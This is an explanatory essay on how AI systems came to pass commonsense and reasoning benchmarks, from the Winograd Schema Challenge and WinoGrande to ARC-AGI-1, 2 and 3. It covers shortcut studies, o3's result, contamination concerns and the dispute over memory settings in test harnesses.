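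WinoGrande was also good training material for the original challenge. RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the 273 schemas after fine-tuning on the older puzzles and 90.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. WinoGrande was a harder test, but by 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored 91.3% on it. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of WinoGrande's sentences broke Levesque's rules and that 56% of the filtered sentences no longer had their twins.

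### The search for shortcuts

A high score could reflect knowledge of the world or flaws in the questions. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair, Emami and colleagues looked for schemas that can be solved by word association. They showed three people the two nouns and only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun, such as "get it repaired" with the choices "tree" and "roof". All three saw a strong association with just one of the nouns in 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.5%. A large version of GPT-2 scored 91.9% on those sentences and 65.7% on the rest.

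The gap shows that GPT-2 benefited from association, but there were too few of these sentences to explain its overall score of 69.2%. Another of their tests cast more doubt on that score. They swapped the two nouns in 131 sentences where this also swapped the right answer, for example by having Janie rather than Emma refuse to pass the ball. GPT-2 should have changed its answer every time, but did so in only 63% of cases.

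Elazar and colleagues tested a much stronger system, RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande. They gave it credit for a pair only if it got both sentences right, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. Under this scoring, RoBERTa's accuracy on the original schemas fell from 89.71% to 79.41%.

That drop is less serious than it looks. RoBERTa made 28 mistakes on single sentences and failed 28 of the set's 136 complete pairs, so it never got both halves of a pair wrong. In each failed pair it chose the same noun twice. In the other 108 it correctly changed its answer when the word changed. A program that always ignored the changed word would have got no pairs right.

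RoBERTa might still have been matching the changed word with a noun by association. Elazar and colleagues tested this by deleting both nouns from each sentence, leaving text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and asking RoBERTa to choose between the nouns. It got 40% of pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, it got 34%. So the original schemas contain shortcuts despite their careful design, but shortcuts of this kind explain only part of RoBERTa's 79% score. Removing the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had flagged barely changed its score on complete sentences.

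Elazar and colleagues also objected that models might get the knowledge from fine-tuning. A training sentence about steel being harder than wood could help a model with a schema about a steel ball crashing through a table, but the model would learn nothing from it about styrofoam. They therefore tested models without fine-tuning, by filling in the right noun and asking which of the two special words should follow. On WinoGrande, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

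Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models performed randomly, but the models did better on the original schemas. The best model, ALBERT, solved 58% of those pairs, and still solved 55% after the researchers removed the sentences flagged for association. They gave more weight to WinoGrande because it had fewer shortcuts, but admitted that its sentences are less natural, which might have confused models trained on ordinary text. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that models of that period had patchy knowledge and relied heavily on fine-tuning to use it.

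### The organizers concede defeat

Davis and Morgenstern, who had organized the contest, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with a group that included Gary Marcus and Vid Kocijan. Marcus had helped develop the challenge, and in 2020 he and Davis had published an article arguing that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". Kocijan had led the work that raised BERT's score to 72.5%.

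Kocijan and colleagues concede that machines have largely overcome the challenge. They say its problems were easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed in the third aim of adequately testing commonsense reasoning. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people seem to. They also admit that language models would probably do well on schemas about subjects the collection doesn't cover.

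They still deny that the systems had common sense, mainly for these reasons:

- Language models continued to give nonsensical answers to other questions about everyday life.
- Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice.
- A fine-tuned model might be able to use what it knew about containers to interpret a pronoun but not for anything else.
- The schemas covered only a small part of common sense. They hardly touched on crafts or farming, for example, and did not deal with ethical questions.

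The failure to recognize explanations is the most telling of these arguments, because it involves the same sentences the models had answered correctly. The narrow coverage is a weaker argument, given their own admission that subjects are missing. All of this evidence concerns models from about 2022 or earlier.

### Who had expected this?

Some people voiced this reservation before the result. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he set his record. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the organizers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Charles Ortiz,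 later a co-organizer, and others suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers, but the organizers left this out because they saw no clear way to grade explanations.

Kocijan and colleagues reported these warnings after the result, although they date each one and quote Hofstadter's email at length. They say the critics were right, which is fair on the main point, but Hofstadter also expected engineers to devise tricks for this one narrow problem. GPT-3, which scored 88.3%, was a general-purpose model, not one built to interpret pronouns.

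The organizers' published statements suggest otherwise. Before the contest, they had said that a winner should be able to support many kinds of commonsense reasoning. In April 2020, after RoBERTa had passed 90%, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), which Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern co-wrote, still described the schemas as "in principle requiring a deep understanding" of the text. Their reservation about the test therefore came after the result, and to their credit they presented it as a change of mind.

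Someone who agreed with Hofstadter would not have been surprised by the result and had little reason to change their view of AI. The organizers had much more reason to change theirs, because they had believed both that the schemas required common sense and that programs trained on text would not acquire it. Once such programs passed, at least one of those beliefs had to be wrong. The organizers gave up the first, but an optimist could just as reasonably give up the second, since the score is consistent with either choice.

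### The case for taking the pass at face value

An optimist can argue that the organizers' original view was right and the systems had acquired some common sense. GPT-3 did almost as well as the fine-tuned models without any fine-tuning. The shortcuts that tests found explained only part of RoBERTa's success. Training on WinoGrande also helped RoBERTa with a different task, picking the likelier cause or effect of an event. It scored 84.4% without any training on that task, while guessing would score 50%. Sakaguchi and colleagues took this as a sign that commonsense knowledge had carried over. On this view, the organizers' warning against confusing a task with a method also applies to their own argument, because a machine might have common sense without acquiring or using it as people do.

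Models may have done well partly because they had seen the schemas in training. The schemas had been online for years, and GPT-3's training text included some of them. Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa could solve the trophy example even with the nouns deleted, probably because it had memorized the famous sentence. But memorization cannot explain all of the models' success. The language benchmark GLUE includes a test based on schemas that Davis and his colleagues had not published, and in June 2019 a RoBERTa system scored 89% on it, compared with about 96% for people.

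On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the optimist's case: these models had learned a fair amount about everyday situations from text, and could use it to interpret pronouns in sentences they had not seen. It also shows that the organizers were wrong about the value of large amounts of text. It does not support their original prediction that a system able to interpret such pronouns would also be good at planning, diagnosis and other tasks.

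Later scores add little. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande results of 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. These models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations before those of late 2026, so their scores are at best a minimum for what current systems can do. Contamination is also a growing problem. WinoGrande has a hidden test set, but many researchers report results on a smaller public set.

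*A Human-Machine Collaboration Framework for the Development of Schemas* (2024) argues for a higher pass mark, under which AI will not have reached human level until it scores 100% on every type of schema. The volunteers who tried out the 2016 contest questions averaged 91%.

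## ARC-AGI-1: François Chollet's puzzles and the result of December 2024

The organizers of the Winograd contest concluded that a machine could pass their test without common sense only after machines had passed it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to prevent that problem. He argued that skill at a known task never shows that a machine is intelligent, because its engineers can "buy" as much skill as they like.

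### Skill and intelligence

Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as the makers of the chess machine Deep Blue did, or by giving it more practice. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. Within days of its public release, however, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

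Skill at chess is a good sign of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn the game and a strong player must be good at learning. A machine may have reached the same level without being good at learning. Chollet used this point to answer the common complaint that whenever a program succeeds at something, skeptics say it isn't really thinking. In his view, only a test of learning many unfamiliar tasks could show intelligence, so skill at a single task could never have shown it.

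He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems reach the same level on the same range of new tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

This definition needs a measure of how far a new task goes beyond the practice examples. Chollet called it generalization difficulty:

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

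Here T is the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly, and S is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. The ratio is 0 if T already passes the test and 1 if T is no help in producing S.

In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. No general method can calculate the exact length of the shortest program that fits, and Chollet admitted that his test did not measure generalization difficulty.

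### The puzzles

Chollet published the test with his paper as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He later renamed it ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence, and the original set is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

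Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, give an easy example. Every red cell gains four yellow cells, one at each corner, and every blue cell gains four orange cells, one on each side. Light blue and magenta cells stay as they are. Suppose the new grid has nine rows and nine columns, with a red cell in row 3, column 3, a blue cell in row 7, column 6, and a magenta cell in row 2, column 8. The solver must keep those three cells and add eight more:

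- Yellow in row 2, columns 2 and 4, and in row 4, columns 2 and 4.
- Orange in row 6, column 6; row 8, column 6; and row 7, columns 5 and 7.

An answer with a single wrong cell gets no credit. Knowing the rule for one puzzle doesn't help with the next, which might involve completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle.

The puzzles contain no words and require no facts from school. Chollet assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early: knowing that objects hold together, persist, and can touch and push each other, being able to count to about ten, and understanding simple geometry. He listed these assumptions so that people and machines would start with the same knowledge.

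The original set had 1,000 puzzles, most of them handmade. Chollet published 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. By 2024 there were two hidden sets of 100 puzzles each, one private and one "semi-private". Contest entries ran on the private set without internet access. Commercial models were tested on the semi-private set, because testing them means sending the puzzles to the companies that run them. Solvers originally had three attempts at each puzzle and later two.

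People do well on these puzzles, but scores vary with the person and the puzzle set. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. Ten online workers attempted each public evaluation puzzle, and 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The often-quoted figure of 85% for an average person comes from the easier training puzzles.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on ARC. That included deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is used to build LLMs. He expected the solution to come from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output. He thought a machine that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims "highly speculative" and warned that the puzzles might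 have shortcuts he had missed.

### The slow years

To look for shortcuts, Chollet ran a contest on the competition site Kaggle in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes. The winner scored 20% on the private set by brute force, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduced the examples. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 got 0% on the public puzzles. After two more contests, the record at the end of 2023 was 33%.

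*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) attributed the slow rise to a lack of progress toward general intelligence. A simpler explanation is that few people were working on ARC. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, had asked AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area about it for several years, and fewer than 10% of those he met had heard of it.

The 2020 contest had also exposed a weakness in the test. No single entry scored above 20%, but between them the entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, all by some form of brute force. Chollet and colleagues concede that a large part of the set is therefore a poor test of intelligence.

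### What Chollet and Knoop said in June 2024

On June 11, 2024, Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize, worth more than $1 million in total, with a grand prize for the first team to reach 85%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them both that day in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

Chollet described an LLM as a huge memory full of small programs. In his account, the model can retrieve a program that fits a familiar problem but cannot put together a new one on the spot for an unfamiliar problem, however simple. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. Models could decode the shifts common online, such as three or five, but failed on an unusual one such as nine. He argued that making models larger would add to their store of programs without making them more intelligent.

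Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. When Patel asked whether such a score would put AI on track for AGI, he answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that developers had not tried to anticipate the test. He considered it cheating to train a model on millions of generated puzzles, because some would resemble the hidden ones, but he had no objection to letting a model write and run code. He said a legitimate solution would be "a huge milestone" on the way to AGI, though not AGI itself. Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve.

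The most useful exchange was about what LLMs lacked. Patel said his optimistic friends also thought scaling was not enough. They expected models to need some way of reasoning through a problem while working on it, but thought this would be fairly easy to add within a couple of years. Chollet replied that this was the hard part. He wanted neural networks to guide a search through possible programs.

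### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had started work on the puzzles a few days before the interview. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reported the result of about six days' work with OpenAI's leading model of the time. His method had four steps:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as images and text, with worked examples of careful reasoning.
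2. Have it write about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
3. Pick the 12 most promising, show GPT-4o what they got wrong, and have it write about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. Keep the programs that reproduce all the examples, run them on the new grid, and submit the three most common answers.

This method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Correcting the programs contributed 13 of the 50 points, and each doubling of the number of programs added about 3.

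Contamination probably explains little of the result, even though the public puzzles had been online for years. In a later test with 2,048 programs per puzzle, the method scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one.

Greenblatt argued that anyone who accepted his result had to give up one of three claims:

- Solving half of these puzzles requires at least some learning at the time of the test.
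- Choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- LLMs never learn anything while working on a problem.

He gave up the third. Searching through 6,000 random Python programs would not solve the puzzles, so GPT-4o must have understood enough from the examples to write programs close to the right one. He expected ARC to become one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale".

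That October, Knoop and Chollet (2024) described the method as brute-force search in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. They said beating ARC this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, whereas a person thinks of two or three possible rules and checks them. The estimate is reasonable, since at 3 points per doubling, going from 43% to 85% takes 14 doublings, or about 34 million programs.

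The objection shows that GPT-4o was very inefficient, but not that it was only fetching stored programs. It wrote correct programs for puzzles in a hidden set, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot compose new programs. But GPT-4o scored only 5% when asked directly for the answer, and most of the improvement came from the kind of search Chollet had been recommending. He had also approved of using code before he saw the result.

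### From 33% to 55.5%

The contest ended on November 10, after 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. Nobody reached 85%. MindsAI, the team of Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, had the best score on the private set, 55.5%. It had also held the 33% record. The team did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%.

Both teams relied on test-time training, which trains a model further on each puzzle before it answers. Cole and Osman's program takes one of a puzzle's example pairs and treats it as a question with a known answer. It makes many variants by swapping colors and rotating or flipping the grids, trains briefly on these, and then attempts the real question. This roughly tripled its accuracy. MindsAI had also trained its model on large numbers of generated puzzles, which Chollet had called a way to cheat if taken far enough.

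Chollet and colleagues reported that ARC was unbeaten on December 5, 2024. Nobody had won its $600,000 grand prize in five months of competition, which they called "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI announced its o3 result on December 20.

### The o3 result

OpenAI's o1, released that September, was the first of its models to work through a problem in a long chain of written reasoning before answering. An early version, o1-preview, had scored only 18% on the semi-private puzzles. Its successor, o3, did far better:

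| System | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the 2020 contest | Private | 20% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly (2024) | Semi-private | 5% |
| Greenblatt's method with GPT-4o (2024) | Semi-private | 43% |
| o1-preview (2024) | Semi-private | 18% |
| MindsAI (2024) | Private | 55.5% |
| o3, 6 attempts per puzzle (2024) | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| o3, 1,024 attempts per puzzle (2024) | Semi-private | 87.5% |

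In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's score a genuine breakthrough and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

The 87.5% score passed the 85% mark but could not win the prize, which required entrants to publish their code, be tested on the private set and use far less computing power. Contest entries could use about $10 worth of computing. ARC Prize now estimates that o3 cost about $26 per puzzle in the first run and $4,560 in the second. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

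These costs are rough estimates that ARC Prize has revised as OpenAI's prices changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772. At the price used for the page's other current figures, the run would cost about $8,900, so the $66,772 looks like a leftover from an earlier revision.

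OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the public training puzzles, or 75% of them. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those puzzles for training, and 300 is far fewer than the millions he had objected to. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside the company could say how much it helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one that set the record.

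### Did deep learning refute Chollet or follow his advice?

An optimist could say that deep learning had beaten a test designed to be out of its reach. In June, Chollet had called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He wanted a system built around program search, with neural networks in a supporting role. As far as outsiders could tell, o3 was still a language model, and it reasoned in ordinary words rather than by writing and running programs. Cole and Osman make a similar case for their own system. It used a standard neural network and training procedure, and in their early trials it did better when it produced the grid directly than when it wrote code.

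Chollet thought o3 succeeded because OpenAI had added what he had said was missing. Making the older kind of model larger had raised scores only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in four years. He thought o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged which looked promising, though he admitted this was speculation. He counted each chain as a program written in English. He also noted that, unlike the approach he had recommended, o3 could not check its programs by running them and depended on examples of reasoning labeled by human experts.

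In the published results, going from 6 to 1,024 attempts per puzzle raised the score by only 12 points, so most of o3's lead over earlier models did not come from making many attempts. Each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to try out several ideas and abandon the bad ones. Chollet would call that search, while an optimist would call it a language model thinking at length, so much of their disagreement is about terminology.

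Chollet and the optimists had disagreed more clearly about how hard such a system would be to build, and the optimists were right about that. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year, but o3 passed that mark in six months. He gave no probability, but if he meant 10% and an optimist would have said 50%, the result favors the optimist by 5 to 1.

In his published forecasts, Greenblatt gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially improve on ARC, which they did. He also gave a 70% chance that three engineers with $10 million and a year could train GPT-4o to beat a typical online worker for under $100 per puzzle. Nobody ran that exact project, but o3's cheaper run beat the score of about 70% that he guessed such a worker would get.

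Chollet's explanation also changed after the result. In October, he and Knoop wrote that o1 was an important advance but "not a departure" from the broader approach of improving models by training them on more things. In December, he wrote that the o series had fixed the basic limitation of LLMs. He can still claim that LLMs cannot adapt to new problems, but only if he treats o3 as something other than an LLM. Readers in October could not have known he would make that distinction.

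Still, Chollet conceded more than the Winograd organizers had. He accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, an ability he had said in June would change his mind about LLMs.

It is less clear how well the score measures intelligence as Chollet defined it. ARC limits the examples a solver sees for each puzzle, but it doesn't count the vast amount of text a model has already learned from. Computing cost is a separate matter. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures skill at this kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

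*PotARCin* (2026) reports that models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 by September 2026. It uses the original puzzles to examine whether a model that solves one has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related puzzles. The score alone doesn't show this, because in most ARC puzzles the solver applies the rule to only one new grid.

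## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: new versions, fast saturation and the argument over test setups

François Chollet and Mike Knoop's nonprofit, ARC Prize, released a harder set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the original set. A year later it launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with games. By September 2026 the best models had scored above 90% on both, although on ARC-AGI-3 they needed software that let them remember more.

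### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 kept the colored grids and unstated rules of the original, but its puzzles required solvers to combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the average time a person needs at about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one of the original puzzles.

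The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ARC Prize also describes the puzzles as 100% solvable by people, which is easy to mistake for a human score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the figure means at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved at least part of it.

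Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual contest | 24% (private set) |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

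The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. Poetiq's harness had the model revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. NVARC spent $0.20 per puzzle.

### What the models knew about the format

By the end of 2025, ARC Prize suspected that models were doing well partly because their training data included this kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colors. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. It could only have learned this color code in training.

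Chollet and colleagues called the problem "knowledge overfitting". As Chollet had warned in 2024, a model may have practiced on puzzles very similar to the hidden ones. For example, a developer could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles and leave little new in the hidden set. Chollet and colleagues thought something like this was happening, "accidentally or intentionally", but could not tell how much it raised scores.

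The color code is weak evidence for that suspicion. It shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, but Chollet had published hundreds of puzzles years earlier, so it does not show that Google had trained Gemini on generated ones. NVARC did rely heavily on generated puzzles and still scored only 24%, though with a far smaller model.

The same paper made the broader claim that AI reasoning was reliable only where a model already knew enough about the subject and had some way of checking its answers. People could reason outside what they knew, and Chollet and colleagues thought that getting machines to do the same would take new ideas. If they were right, models that did well on ARC puzzles should struggle with an unfamiliar format.

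### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which provided that format, launched on March 25, 2026, at an event where Chollet talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It has 135 short games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, players can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but they have to discover what these actions do and how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

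ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the games. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could play both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

Of the 135 games, only 25 are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, so the new split gave developers much less to train on. ARC Prize also gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones.

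ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco to check that people could solve the games. It paid them a fee for each 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they finished. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten players completed all its levels. ARC Prize again described the games as 100% solvable by people, but the records in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that players finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

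### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 was the first version to measure learning efficiency directly, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. It compares how many actions a system takes to finish a level with how many a person needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each one.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when there is an even number of them. If the baseline is h and the system takes a actions, then:

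level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The formula printed in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%. A level the system doesn't finish scores zero.

The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average that gives later levels more weight:

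game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here S₁ is the score on the first level, and so on. A game's score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average of all game scores.

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Level score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
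| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

On level 3, (20 / 16)² is 1.56, so the limit reduces the score to 1.15. The last column adds up to 7.95 and the weights to 15, so the system scores 53% on the game. Because it completed only the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%. If it had finished level 5 in 80 actions, twice the baseline, its score would have risen only to 61%.

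Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. The complaint is partly fair, because the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure measures efficiency. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the AI formula. But the scoring doesn't explain the remaining gap between 48% and less than 1%.

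ARC Prize made the scoring slightly easier in April 2026. The original baseline was the second-best player on each level, so one person's lucky guess could set a standard almost nobody could match. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It said these changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

### The dispute over memory

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a preview contest the previous summer, a much simpler program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later.

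ARC Prize decided to test models with as little supporting software as possible after seeing how much a specialized harness could raise scores. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses reflected the designers' skill more than the model's intelligence.

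On July 29, OpenAI argued that the official software also held models back. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders described two problems:

- After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
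- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest messages. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 of them.

OpenAI retested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning lets the model see its earlier private reasoning, and compaction summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

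The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its April report, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. Under the official setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so OpenAI's result did not show that Sol was ahead of Opus 5.

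Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point about the settings. The Decoder reported that he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but did not object to general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer could use. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

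This was a reasonable distinction, consistent with what ARC Prize had written before the dispute. In its April report, ARC Prize objected to harnesses with built-in strategies for the games, and retained reasoning contains no such strategies. The human testers could also remember why they had made their earlier moves. ARC Prize still had a reason to keep the basic setup, which gives every company's model the same conditions. It also believes a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

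### Two scores for each model

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under two setups and said it would publish both scores from then on. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
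|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model and does not name the harness. It gives the Provider Adapter scores for both Astra models, so Gemini's 99.1% is probably a Provider Adapter score too. The November scores on the standard harness come from two posts by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

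TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a huge gain for eight weeks. The best models still score differently on that harness, so by the usual definition ARC-AGI-3 is saturated only with the Provider Adapter.

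ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the standard harness with maximum effort. Forgetting, rather than an inability to work out the games, seems to explain most of the points it lost on the standard harness.

Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

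### Did ARC Prize change its mind about what the test meant?

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and had effectively reached human parity on it. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had matched human performance by the benchmark's own measure, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize mostly did not move the goalposts, though critics often accuse AI skeptics of doing so. It had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It had also acknowledged that the gap it was trying to measure would change as AI improved, and that it would need new versions of the test.

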